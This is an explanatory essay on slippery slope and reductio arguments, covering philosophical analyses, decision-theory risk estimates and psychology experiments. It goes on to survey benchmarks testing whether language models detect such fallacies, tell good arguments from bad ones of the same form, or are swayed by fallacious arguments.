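| What could fill the gap? | A list of owners makes confiscation cheaper and legally easier | The ban changes attitudes, or gives opponents of abortion momentum |
| What is the weakest link? | That enough people would want prohibition | That banning one method would affect decisions about others |
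| Must the last step follow? | No, the speaker says "might" | No, the speaker says "might" |
| Is the outcome bad? | Depends on one's view of gun ownership | Depends on one's view of abortion |
| Could a bright line stop the slide? | A constitutional right to own guns | A constitutional right to abortion |

Volokh describes six routes from gun registration to confiscation. Registration might change attitudes to gun ownership, pass as one of many small changes that people ignore, give gun-control campaigners momentum, or discourage people from buying guns and so shrink the group that votes to protect them. He finds none of these four very plausible. The other two, which he finds plausible, depend on the list of owners. The list would show the police where to search, and it might give them legal grounds to search there, whereas searching every house in the country would violate the Constitution.

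Two careful judges could rank the gun and abortion arguments differently. The abortion argument has to rely on the kinds of route that Volokh doubts in the case of guns, which seems to make it weaker. But a list of gun owners matters only if somebody wants to use it, whereas many opponents of abortion openly seek broader restrictions, so the speaker doesn't have to explain where the demand for the last step would come from.

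Volokh argues that whether gun registration leads to a gun ban depends on whether other voters, legislators and judges will keep treating the two differently, even though the difference is easy to state. He suggests that a constitutional right can help. If the courts will block a total ban, people can vote for a small restriction with less fear of where it leads.

The law has changed since 2003 in ways that affect the two arguments differently. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that the Constitution protects an individual right to own a gun, and in 2022 that it does not protect a right to abortion. The gun argument now faces a legal barrier that the Court had not yet recognised in 2003, while the abortion argument no longer faces the constitutional barrier it did then. The relative strength of two matched arguments can therefore change even if their wording doesn't, and a model may rate the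 abortion argument higher because of these rulings.

### Is the logical slope the only real one?

Hinton thinks most of these arguments aren't a distinct kind. He says Walton's scheme seems to have been written to fit the heroin example, and that even this example isn't a slippery slope, because an addict who takes another dose isn't committed to thinking it reasonable. Chemical dependence leads to the next dose, much as the current carries the factory's waste downstream. Every serious consequence comes at the end of a chain of small events, so Hinton doesn't think a long chain creates a new form of argument, though it makes a better story.

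What he does accept as distinct is the logical slope, in which the first step removes one's grounds for refusing later ones:

1. Accepting the first proposal would break a principle that people have accepted until now.
2. People need that principle to argue against later proposals.
3. The last of those proposals is clearly undesirable.
4. Therefore, they should reject the first proposal.

This argument differs from the reductios of the previous section because the first proposal doesn't imply the last. The last may never be proposed, but if it is, those who accepted the first will have no argument against it. There is also no grey zone between the two, since accepting the first proposal already means giving up the principle.

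Hinton tests the scheme on the argument that same-sex marriage will lead to marriage with children, close relatives or animals. The principle at stake is that marriage joins a man and a woman. Same-sex marriage does break this principle, and nearly everyone thinks the later marriages would be bad. But nobody needs the principle to oppose them. A man may not marry his sister or a female animal, so the rules against such marriages must rest on something other than the sex of the partners.

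His euthanasia example is harder to dismiss, because its premises can be disputed but none is plainly false. The principle is that doctors always try to preserve life, and the feared result is assisted suicide on demand. Doctors already withhold some treatments from dying patients, so the principle may not be in force. They could also refuse many requests on the grounds that every other remedy should be tried first, and some libertarians would welcome the result. The scheme at least shows what the two sides should be arguing about.

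The gun argument is weak as a logical slope. Someone who accepts registration can still say that people have a right to own guns, just as they can register cars without agreeing that the state may seize them. The strength of the abortion argument depends on why lawmakers ban the procedure. If their reason is that the method is unusually cruel, that reason doesn't extend to other methods. If their reason is that the foetus has a right to life, supporters of the ban will find it hard to explain why that right doesn't count against other abortions too. The abortion argument may therefore be the stronger logical slope, though the gun argument has the more concrete causal route.

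Walton could reply that his scheme covers both causal and logical links, because it only specifies that one step leads to another. Real arguments often contain both. In the flag-burning case he finds four drivers, including the force of precedent and the vagueness of "free speech". Logical slopes can also have effects that logic doesn't require, because people may treat two cases alike despite a good distinction between them. A voter who considered only Hinton's kind would miss those effects.

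Hinton admits that he may be accused of hijacking the term, but his more important point is that the two kinds of link need different evidence. Figures on public opinion can't show that a principle rules something out, and voters won't necessarily respect a distinction between two policies just because it is neat. A judge can accept this and still call both kinds slippery slopes, as most people do.

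### Why people might not stop

Rizzo and Whitman collect three objections to slippery slope arguments. The first is that if the last step is bad, people can refuse to take it when they reach it. The second is that if the first step leads to disaster, sensible people will already count that against it, so it shouldn't look attractive now. The third is that if people do choose the last step one day, it must look good to them then, and it's unclear why today's opinion should count for more than theirs.

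Volokh answers the first objection by defining a slippery slope as one where *others* make the later decision. A moderate supporter of registration can promise never to support confiscation, but can't make that promise for other voters. The second objection assumes that people have already thought through the consequences. Volokh notes that voters have limited time and information, so they can learn something new from a warning.

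A slide can even happen when nobody changes their mind. Corner and colleagues take an example from the British debate over identity cards, based on a mechanism Volokh describes. Some voters would prefer no cards to compulsory ones, but would rather have compulsory cards than a costly compromise. Suppose the electorate divides like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
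|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Voluntary cards | No cards | Compulsory cards |
| 30% | No cards | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards |
| 40% | Compulsory cards | Voluntary cards | No cards |

Voluntary cards beat no cards by 70 to 30 in the first vote, and compulsory cards beat voluntary cards by 70 to 30 in the second. The moderates in the top row got their first choice and then ended up with their last, so they had a good reason to vote against the policy they liked best. If the first vote had been between no cards and compulsory cards, no cards would have won by 60 to 40. A majority would still like to abolish the compulsory scheme, so the slope also depends on something that makes it hard to go back, such as the money already spent.

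This example doesn't fit the definition that Corner and colleagues give, because nobody re-evaluates compulsory cards. That is a reason to prefer Volokh's.

The objection about future opinion is harder to answer, because history offers good examples. LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, quotes a preacher who opposed the abolition of slavery in the United States because a black man might then become a governor or a judge. The preacher predicted correctly but was wrong to think the outcome would be terrible. A slippery slope argument can therefore fail even when its prediction is correct, and no evidence about probabilities will reveal the mistake.

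### Working out the risk

Walton's questions help find gaps in an argument but don't show how much each gap matters. Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, similarly objects to theories that judge arguments by the rules of good discussion, because we need to know how strong an argument is before we can decide whether a speaker has met the burden of proof. Corner and colleagues instead use decision theory, which weighs each possible outcome by its probability and by how good or bad it would be.

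Suppose a slippery slope argument has five steps, and each has a probability of 0.9 once the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If each step has a probability of 0.7, the chance falls to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so the final outcome can be unlikely even when the speaker is right that every step is likely.

This calculation is easy to misuse. Each probability has to be conditional on the steps before it:

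P(all five steps) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1 to 4).

A country might have a 5% chance of banning rifles now, but a 60% chance once it has banned handguns. A critic who multiplies today's probabilities for each step will greatly underestimate the risk. The product also covers only one route. If several routes lead from registration to confiscation, the total chance is higher than that of any single route. So a speaker who answers Walton's questions by spelling out every step may make the link easier to believe while describing a less probable series of events.

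Even the total chance isn't what the argument depends on. Suppose prohibition has a 17% chance with registration and a 15% chance without it. Most of the risk was there anyway, and registration adds only 2 percentage points. Write *r* for this rise in probability, *H* for the harm of the last step and *G* for the benefit of the first. Then the first step does more harm than good, on average, if

*r* × *H* > *G*.

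If prohibition would do 1,000 units of harm and registration would do 10 units of good, the added risk amounts to 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units of expected harm. This outweighs the benefit, even though there is still an 83% chance that prohibition never happens. Any rise of more than 1 percentage point in the chance of prohibition would be enough to outweigh the benefit. If prohibition would do only 400 units of harm, the added risk would amount to 8 units, and registration would be worth it.

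The first step has to cause the rise. Van der Burg gives the example of informed consent, the rule that doctors need a patient's agreement before treatment. Its spread might come before wider acceptance of infanticide without causing it, if both result from growing respect for individual choice. In that case, refusing to accept informed consent would not prevent wider acceptance of infanticide.

Very large harms need particular care, because multiplying by a big enough number can make any risk look decisive. LaFollette compares the claim that nuclear power could lead to a meltdown with the claim that educating the poor could. The outcome is equally terrible in both cases, but we have evidence that the action makes it more likely only in the first. A full estimate also has to include the risks of refusing the first step, such as greater dependence on fossil fuels if we refuse nuclear power.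 It should also count any way the step may make the feared outcome less likely, for instance if registration satisfied voters who would otherwise have demanded a ban.

A slippery slope argument can be a fallacy if it claims that the outcome will "inevitably" follow, because a chain of merely likely steps can't support certainty. A low probability alone doesn't make it a fallacy. According to van der Burg, Walton likewise reserves the word "fallacy" for speakers who push too hard or put the argument too strongly. Replacing "inevitably" with "possibly" often leaves a reasonable argument, and a fair grader would mark down the exaggeration without treating the risk as zero.

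### How people judge these arguments

Corner and colleagues tested whether people respond to probability and harm as decision theory recommends. In their 2006 study, 60 psychology students at Cardiff University each read four slippery slope arguments and rated how convincing they were on a scale from 0 to 10. The topics were identity cards, euthanasia, newspaper deliveries to a small shop and postal deliveries to houses with vicious dogs.

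The researchers varied how likely and how bad the outcome seemed. In the euthanasia scenario, for example, some students read that doctors would find it hard to write clear guidelines, while others read that most hospital patients weren't worried. The feared result was either "medical murder" or patients feeling that their lives were less worthwhile. Students rated the arguments significantly higher when the outcome seemed more likely, and also when it seemed worse. Arguments with both features scored highest, and those with neither scored lowest.

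Decision theory also predicts that an outcome's probability and severity should multiply, so that severity matters more when the outcome is more likely. The study didn't find a significant effect of this kind. Corner and colleagues suspect it had too few participants, and say later work did find the effect. The results show that people's ratings moved in the right direction, but not that the ratings themselves were right, since nobody knows what score a given argument about vicious dogs deserves.

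A second experiment, with another 60 students, examined why a slide might actually happen. The students read about an invented dispute in Finland, where land with many large animal species could win protection from building. Areas with 114 and 149 species had been refused protection, while areas with 224 and 259 had received it. The new case, Location X, had 179 species.

Some students learned that another area, Location I, had also won protection. When Location I had 194 species, 11 of 15 students said that Location X should win protection too. When it had 218, none of 15 did. At 194 species, Location I was the known case closest to X, so accepting this borderline case moved the boundary for protection. At 218, the closest known case was instead an area with 149 species that had been refused protection.

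Other students instead read a slippery slope argument in which builders didn't much mind losing Location I but feared that protecting it would lead to protection for Location X. They rated the argument 4.0 on average when Location I had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. So they found the argument more convincing in the same conditions in which other students actually extended protection from Location I to Location X. This is good evidence that slippery slopes can have a basis in how people classify things, though comparing species counts is much simpler than judging which gun laws are alike.

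Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011) extended this work in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. In their experiments, arguments again seemed stronger when the outcome was more probable. They also seemed stronger when the two ends of the slope were more alike, because people were then more likely to put both in the same category. Haigh, Wood and Stewart illustrate this in *Slippery Slope Arguments imply opposition to change* with British drug laws, which place the least harmful illegal drugs in Class C. "If the state legalises Class C drugs, it will end up legalising Class B drugs" should seem stronger than the same warning with automatic weapons in place of Class B drugs.

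If two policies are similar, one is more likely to lead to the other, but dissimilar policies can also be linked. For example, a gun register is not much like a house search, yet the strongest mechanism Volokh describes connects them.

Haigh and colleagues mainly studied what listeners infer about the speaker. They showed 23 people 24 slippery slope arguments, such as a warning that legalizing voluntary euthanasia would eventually lead to legal involuntary euthanasia. The speaker never explicitly opposed the proposal, but participants inferred opposition 76.8% of the time and support only 0.5% of the time. Anyone who gives a language model such an argument may therefore also be revealing their own view of the proposal.

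In another study, 45 students put the average probability of the bad outcomes at 0.18, and at 0.25 if the proposal went ahead. They still thought the arguments strongly implied that the proposal should be rejected. Haigh and colleagues suggest a cost-benefit explanation, in which even a small rise in a serious risk can outweigh a modest benefit.

The rise from 0.18 to 0.25 understates the difference the proposal makes, because the 0.18 already allows for the chance that the proposal goes ahead. If the students gave that a 30% chance, their estimates would imply a probability of 0.15 without the proposal, and the difference would be 10 points instead of 7. But the study doesn't show that reading the arguments changed anyone's estimate, because the students gave all their ratings together, with the argument in front of them, and may have seen the connection already.

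The speaker's known views also affected how readers responded. Readers took about 2.2 seconds to read the second half of an argument when the speaker supported the proposal, compared with about 1.9 seconds when the speaker opposed it or had no stated view. In a separate study, 45 students found the same arguments less persuasive from speakers who supported the proposal. This seems surprising, since a supporter who admits a danger has less reason to exaggerate it. Perhaps speakers looked confused when they argued against a proposal they supported.

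These are small studies, mostly of students. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025), a study of ideological differences in slippery slope thinking, found only a few earlier lines of psychological research on such thinking.

### Should people avoid slippery slope arguments?

In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, Enoch (2001) makes a slippery slope argument against using them. These arguments rely on the claim that people are bad at making distinctions and sticking to them. But telling good slippery slope arguments from bad ones also requires a distinction, so if we accept the good ones, we will end up accepting bad ones too. Enoch concludes that we had better not use any.

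A slippery slope argument against using slippery slope arguments can't show that all of them are bad, because it is one itself. It could show that a rule against using them would do less harm than trying to pick out the good ones. Whether the rule would do less harm depends on how often people misjudge these arguments, how much harm those mistakes do, and how many useful warnings the rule would prevent.

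The experiments by Corner and colleagues partly address Enoch's worry. Participants distinguished stronger slippery slope arguments from weaker ones, for reasons that decision theory supports. But the scenarios included reasons why the outcome was likely or unlikely, which political speakers often leave out, and few people feel as strongly about postal deliveries as they do about abortion. Enoch's worry is more serious when readers lack those reasons and have already taken a side.

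LaFollette also advises against these arguments in moral and political debate, although he accepts that some are sound. He thinks they tend to be vague and sway people too easily, and that there is nearly always a better way to make the same point. A speaker who has evidence that a higher speed limit would cause more deaths should present it, and if they have no evidence, a slippery slope argument only hides the lack of it. People who already oppose euthanasia are unlikely to notice that the evidence is missing, whereas nobody worries that one dinner out will lead parents to spend their children's college fund on a cruise.

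He also discusses the gun and abortion arguments and calls them "far from crazy". In the versions he considers, people fear that a small victory will encourage the other side to seek a larger one. He says this is a prediction about how political groups behave and should be judged by what is known about the group. He does not count it as a slippery slope, although Volokh would.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about the name. LaFollette wants people to compare the size and likelihood of the harms and benefits, which is close to what Corner and colleagues recommend. His advice to speakers is sensible, but it doesn't help a judge who has already received a slippery slope argument. Rejecting the argument because of its form could mean ignoring a real risk, so the judge can instead look for the evidence the speaker should have given.

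LaFollette gives the example of an alcoholic, sober for two years, who asks his counsellor whether he can have one drink at an office party. The reply "You'll be drunk every week before long" is a slippery slope argument, and for most people it would be a silly one. It is good advice for this man because the last few times he tried to have just one drink, he went back to getting drunk regularly.

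## Whether models can tell good arguments of these forms from bad ones

Testing whether a language model can judge warnings like the counsellor's requires good and bad arguments of the same form. Most existing tests contain almost no good arguments. These tests come from research on fallacy detection, where a benchmark is a fixed set of labelled texts and a model scores points by reproducing the labels.

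### How fallacy benchmarks work

Many later studies reuse LOGIC, a dataset from 2022. According to *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024), it has 2,449 examples, mostly from quiz websites, in 13 classes such as circular claims and attacks on the speaker. Every example is a fallacy, so LOGIC can be used to test whether a model names fallacies correctly but not whether it recognises a good argument. *Autoformalizing* takes its valid examples from SNLI, a dataset built around descriptions of photographs, so a model could tell the valid examples from the fallacies by subject and style without judging any reasoning.

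LOGIC has no slippery slope class, though it may contain some slippery slopes under another label. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026) used a language model to extract typical patterns from LOGIC's classes, and two of the patterns for hasty generalisation corresponded to slippery slopes.

*MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) merged four earlier datasets and relabelled 200 of the texts. It accepts more than one label for a text when several are reasonable. For example, "my candidate won the last primary, so he will win the next" could be labelled a false cause or an oversimplified cause.

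These benchmarks mostly report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a dataset contains 80 slippery slopes and a model applies that label to 50 texts, 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/50 = 0.8, its recall is 40/80 = 0.5, and

F1 = 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 0.62.

A "macro" F1 is the average over all the classes, with rare classes counting as much as common ones.

GPT-3.5 did best of the 13 models Helwe and colleagues tested, scoring 0.63 for deciding whether a text was fallacious and 0.14 for naming the exact fallacy. Four people who labelled 20 of the texts averaged 0.75 and 0.19, so the scores are low partly because the task is hard and its answers are disputable.

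GPT-4 did better in Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* Its best macro F1 was 0.81 on Reddit comments, 0.51 on LOGIC and 0.42 on US presidential debates. But every Reddit comment in that test contained one of eight fallacies, so the 0.81 measures how well GPT-4 names a fallacy when one is known to be present.

*ArgBench* includes LOGIC and a set of presidential debates among its 46 tasks. In its error analysis, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.51 on LOGIC, and none of three models scored above 0.13 on the debates. The debate task was harder than Pan and colleagues' version because models also had to mark exactly where each fallacy began and ended. Qwen3-32b scored 0.43 on LOGIC with a few worked examples but 0.21 with step-by-step reasoning. When reasoning step by step, it often failed to finish, and *ArgBench* then assigned a random label in place of its answer,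 so the drop is weak evidence that reasoning made its judgement worse.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and their scores average over many kinds of fallacy, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would judge a slippery slope argument.

### What the label covers

*CoCoLoFa* (2024), a dataset of news comments that crowd workers wrote with help from a language model, has a slippery slope class. Its longer definition describes a chain of events in which each connection is unwarranted and each step makes the chain less probable. In its example, a parent keeps a child locked in a closet, reasoning that the child, once out, would roam the house, then the neighbourhood, and finally be kidnapped. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) still uses this definition and example.

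Only the word "unwarranted" in the definition separates bad arguments from good ones, since the chain in a good argument also becomes less probable with each uncertain step. The labeller has to decide how much support is enough. *CoCoLoFa* also gives a shorter definition, in which the speaker asserts that a small first action will "inevitably" lead to a very bad result. That definition fits speakers who overstate their case, but not Volokh's speakers, who say only that the result "might" follow.

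Helwe and colleagues define a fallacy as an argument whose premises do not entail its conclusion. By that standard, every inference that a new fact could undo is a fallacy, and so is even the best slippery slope argument. Pan and colleagues turned the definition into a prompting procedure in which the model extracted the premises and conclusion, judged whether the premises entailed the conclusion, and then named the fallacy. This procedure ranked last among seven prompting methods.

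The top-ranked method had the model restate or summarise the text, consider whether it was reasonable or potentially fallacious, and then choose a label. About 12% of attempts failed under each of the two methods, so failures don't explain the difference in rank. Letting the model judge an argument reasonable may have helped, although most of these datasets contained only fallacies.

### Hits and false alarms

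Suppose a researcher tests a model on 100 bad slippery slope arguments, and the model answers "fallacy" whenever one event is said to lead to another. The model scores 100%, but it would also reject the counsellor's advice and any other good warning, because it has learned to recognise only the form of an argument, not its quality. If the researcher adds 100 good slippery slope arguments, the model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as random guessing.

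Two figures make the problem visible. The hit rate is the share of bad arguments that a judge flags as bad, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good arguments that it flags as bad. Here are four invented judges on the mixed test:

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on bad arguments only | Accuracy on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
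| Strict | 95% | 40% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Lenient | 60% | 5% | 60% | 77.5% |

The strict and lenient judges separate good from bad equally well, but the test with only bad arguments makes the strict one look far better. Psychologists distinguish the two qualities with signal detection theory. Let *H* be the hit rate, *F* the false-alarm rate, and *z* the function that turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.95) ≈ 1.64. Then

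sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

leniency: *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The strict and lenient judges both have a sensitivity of about 1.9, but their leniency is −0.7 and +0.7, respectively. A judge that flags good and bad arguments at the same rate has a sensitivity of zero, whatever that rate is.

*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026) reports both rates for two Llama models from 2024. The test had 150 valid and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. One prompt told the model to classify each argument as "valid" or "fallacy" and briefly explained both words. The other asked, "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?"

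| Model | Prompt | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Valid" or "fallacy" | 98.0% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "Does this argument have…" | 98.7% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "Valid" or "fallacy" | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | "Does this argument have…" | 100% | 74.0% |

The second prompt made both models much less lenient, perhaps because it implies there is a fallacy to find. For the smaller model, *c* fell from about −0.4 to −1.2. Its sensitivity also fell, from about 3.4 to 2.1, but its hit rate is so close to 100% that one or two answers can noticeably change the sensitivity. The F1 score shows little of this. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.73 with the second prompt, while a model that flagged all 300 arguments would have scored 0.67.

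A researcher who used only the first prompt might conclude that Llama judges good arguments well, while the second prompt would suggest that it rejects them. Claims about a model's leniency therefore need results from more than one prompt wording.

Singh's valid arguments were also fairly easy. About 60% contained words that often appear in fallacies, such as "therefore" or "experts say", but few people would hesitate to call these arguments valid. In one, the speaker decides to go to the gym because many studies show that exercise is good for the heart.

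To reduce false alarms, Singh had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of valid and fallacious arguments with similar topics and wording, and used them as extra training data for a small classifier. The classifier's false-alarm rate on the Reddit test fell from 64% to 27%, and its hit rate rose from 84% to 95%. The remaining false alarms included slippery slope arguments backed by evidence. Singh doesn't say how many, but a classifier trained on fallacious slippery slopes would be expected to misjudge arguments like these.

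### Adding good arguments of the same form

A later paper, *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026), examines how often existing benchmarks include such arguments. It uses Walton's schemes and critical questions, which cover many patterns of reasoning besides slippery slopes. For example, a climate argument that cites a climatologist has the same pattern as one that cites a talk-show host, but only the first cites a real expert.

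Two annotators read 183 texts from the "none" classes of four benchmarks, including *CoCoLoFa* and *MAFALDA*. Only three were good arguments that shared a pattern with one of the fallacies. The others used different patterns or weren't arguments. A model can therefore have a low false-alarm rate on these benchmarks without being tested on a good slippery slope argument.

Singh and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the missing arguments, one for each fallacy, on the same topic and with the same pattern but without the flaw. Suppose the original argument is that if the council lets one café put tables on the pavement, nobody will be able to walk through town. A good counterpart might be that the council should refuse the first such request on Bridge Street because, after it approved one on Mill Street, eleven other cafés won approval by citing it, and wheelchair users can no longer get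 past.

As a control, Gemini also wrote a good argument with a different pattern on the same topic. If models flagged the arguments only because a machine had written them, they should treat the two sets alike.

The researchers first tested a small classifier trained on *CoCoLoFa*. It flagged 17% of the benchmark's own "none" texts but 59% of the good counterparts. It labeled the counterparts with the original fallacy 41 percentage points more often than it did the controls. Singh and colleagues don't give the exact difference for slippery slopes, but it was between 32 and 73 points, the range they report for six of the eight fallacies.

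The test was run in August 2026 on three language models that had no special training for it. The main prompt required the models to name one of eight fallacies or answer "none".

| Model | "None" texts flagged | Good counterparts flagged | Extra use of the original fallacy's name, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | 31.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | 45.6 points |
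| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | 25.5 points |

All three models often labelled a good argument as the fallacy that shares its form. Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, did this less often than Haiku 4.5 but still rejected more than a third of the good arguments.

A second prompt asked only whether the argument committed a fallacy, yes or no. All three models then flagged the good counterparts less often than the benchmark's "none" texts, by 8 points for Sonnet 5, 26 for Qwen and 33 for Haiku. The first prompt may have caused trouble partly because "slippery slope" is also an ordinary name for a kind of argument. A model may choose that label from a list because it fits the argument's form, even if it would not call the argument fallacious. The "none" texts also include bare opinions, which a model could reasonably flag as poor arguments when it doesn't have to name the flaw.

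The case that fallacy detectors recognise patterns rather than flaws is therefore strong for the small classifier and weaker for the language models. The language models also had to answer with only a label, without reasoning first, which probably made the task harder. The study doesn't report their hit rates, so readers can't calculate their sensitivity from it.

The counterparts meant to be good arguments seem to be good. Three people who did not know the models' answers judged 72 of them, and a majority accepted 67, including every slippery slope argument in the sample.

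In 2023, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence wrote 14 arguments, one valid and one fallacious for each of seven argument schemes. Singh and colleagues report that the models tested struggled to tell the valid ones from the fallacious ones, though 14 arguments are too few to measure the models' accuracy with any precision. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence later proposed a two-stage system based on answering critical questions, which at least directs a model to the point where good and bad arguments differ.

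Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public competition, searched Reddit comments for good arguments that resemble a particular fallacy. Slippery slopes are one of its eight types, and Singh and colleagues count 55 to 64 good arguments for each type. It is one of the few sources of good slippery slope arguments that people wrote without a researcher's instructions. Singh and colleagues' classifier flagged 26% of Touché's good arguments, compared with 43% of the counterparts they had built from other Reddit comments. Touché's arguments may be easier because a comment can resemble a fallacy only loosely.

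Touché also supplies "enhanced" versions of its texts, rewritten by a person or model that knew the correct labels. In the published example, a commenter calls Honda overrated after two bad cars, and the enhanced version adds that every Honda ever made is exactly the same. The addition makes a weak argument much worse, so success on these versions shows that a model can catch blatant overreach, but political debates require more than that.

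### How far people agree

Hit rates and false-alarm rates are only as good as the labels behind them, and people often disagree about fallacies. Researchers usually report agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Singh had two people label 100 of the arguments from the GPT-4 pairs, and they agreed on 84. If about half the arguments are valid, two people who guess will agree on about 50, so κ = (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

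| Task | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Valid or fallacious, 60 of Singh's Reddit arguments | κ = 0.77 |
| Attacks on the speaker, Reddit | κ = 0.79 |
| One fallacy at a time, other Reddit comments | κ = 0.38 to 0.64, depending on the fallacy |
| Fallacies in presidential debates | α = 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Reasoning structure of fallacies from LOGIC | α = 0.54 |

α is Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic that also equals 1 for perfect agreement. The figure for reasoning structure comes from *Flee the Flaw* (2024). Helwe and colleagues collected the figures for attacks, single fallacies and debates. Touché's arguments, including the slippery slopes, came from the dataset in the third row.

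Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which discussion can fix, but some of it is reasonable. Two of Singh's raters split over "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist", which is a false choice if agnostics count as a third group and true by definition if they don't. Slippery slopes are prone to this kind of split, because one reader may know of a way the first step could lead to the last that another has never heard of. Even writers told to argue badly don't always do so. When experts examined 237 of the comments in *CoCoLoFa*, they judged 12 to be "fallacy-like but valid".

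When people disagree this much, a model that matches 80% of the labels may be as good a judge as the people who assigned them. Small differences between models mean little unless the test uses only arguments that several people judged the same way. Singh and colleagues ran one such check, and their classifier still flagged 30 of 53 counterparts that a majority of annotators had accepted.

### The missing reductios

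None of these benchmarks has a class for reductio ad absurdum or refutational analogy, either as a fallacy or as a form that can be good or bad. The nearest classes cover only bad arguments. LOGIC has "fallacy of extension", attacking an exaggerated version of someone's view. MAFALDA has "appeal to ridicule", making a claim look absurd by misrepresenting it. A fair reductio that made an opponent's actual claim look absurd would have no label of its own.

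Some reductios do appear under other labels. In a Reddit thread in *MAFALDA*, one person asks whether a law degree can lead to a job in finance, and another calls this arrogance and asks, "Why not a brain surgeon?" This is a refutational analogy, and a poor one, because legal training has some use in finance but almost none in surgery. Helwe and colleagues label it an appeal to ridicule. The label correctly marks the argument as bad, but a model could get it right by noticing the mockery, without considering whether the two careers are comparable.

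Another example, from LOGIC, argues that there must be objective right and wrong, because otherwise nobody could condemn torturing babies for fun. (The original says "right" where the argument seems to need "wrong".) As a reductio, it runs:

1. If there is no objective right and wrong, nobody can say that torturing babies for fun is wrong.
2. That is absurd.
3. Therefore, there is objective right and wrong.

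The argument's official label is "appeal to emotion", but *ArgBench* reports that Llama 3.3 70B called it a false dilemma, explaining that someone could reject objective morality and still condemn torture on other grounds. This explanation denies the first premise, as many philosophers would. The model's answer was marked wrong, although it addresses the argument better than the official label does.

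Researchers could build better test items with the method Singh and colleagues used for other argument forms. In one version, a grocer bans all animals, and a critic objects that the rule would exclude guide dogs. In the other, the grocer bans only pets, and the critic makes the same objection. The objection refutes the first rule but not the second, because a guide dog is not a pet in the ordinary sense. Since the alleged consequence is the same in both versions, a model's opinion about excluding guide dogs couldn't explain why it accepted one objection and rejected the other.

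## Whether bad arguments change a model's answer

A model that can explain what is wrong with an argument may still change its answer after reading it. An argument sways a model if the model's stance differs with and without it. Each stance needs to be measured over many runs.

Suppose a model supports gun registration in 80 of 100 runs, but in only 50 of 100 after reading the crude argument that registration will certainly lead to the seizure of every gun. The model might be accepting the exaggeration, or it might be ignoring it and giving some weight to the real risk.

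Whether the change is a fault depends on how the model responds to a good argument of the same length and tone. If a careful argument about the list of owners also lowers support to 50, the model is responding to something the two arguments share rather than to their quality. If the careful argument lowers support to 50 and the crude one only to 75, the model is distinguishing between them, and the small change after the crude argument may not be a fault. If the careful argument leaves support at 80 but the crude one lowers it, the exaggeration itself has swayed the model, which is the clearest failure. Length and tone have to match because a long or confident text might sway a model whatever its quality.

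### Debates between models

*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) introduced LOGICOM, an early benchmark comparing fallacious with ordinary persuasion, in which one language model tries to persuade another. It used 100 topics from a *New York Times* debate series, each with two opposing claims, such as that declawing a cat should be legal and that it should be illegal. GPT-3.5 defended every claim for up to ten rounds against either another GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. In one condition, the defender argued normally. In another, a helper model rewrote the defender's arguments to include fallacies such as personal attacks, false dilemmas and slippery slopes.

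The main reported result was that fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 41% more often than sound arguments did, and GPT-4 69% more often. On average, fallacious arguments convinced GPT-3.5 on 37% of claims and sound arguments on 29%. For GPT-4, the averages were 67% and 37%. These averages imply increases of 28% and 81% rather than 41% and 69%, but both sets of figures show that fallacious arguments convinced the models more often.

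GPT-4 accepted 67% of the claims, or about 134 of 200. The claims came in opposing pairs, so it must have accepted both sides of at least 34 topics, in separate debates, which a debater with settled reasons for its views wouldn't do.

Payandeh and colleagues added a third condition, in which the helper improved the arguments without adding fallacies, to check whether revision alone made them more persuasive. On 28% of claims, GPT-4 was persuaded by the fallacious version but not by the logical one, and the reverse happened on less than 1%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 18% and 10.5%, so the evidence that fallacies made the difference is much weaker.

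Even for GPT-4, bad reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The helper's list of fallacies included "false information", so the helper could invent facts that the ordinary persuader didn't have. If someone cites a study that would settle the question, changing your mind is reasonable unless you have reason to doubt the study exists. There are also no separate results for slippery slopes.

According to *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, earlier research found that larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade. This may apply to good arguments as well as bad ones.

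### Fallacies against known facts

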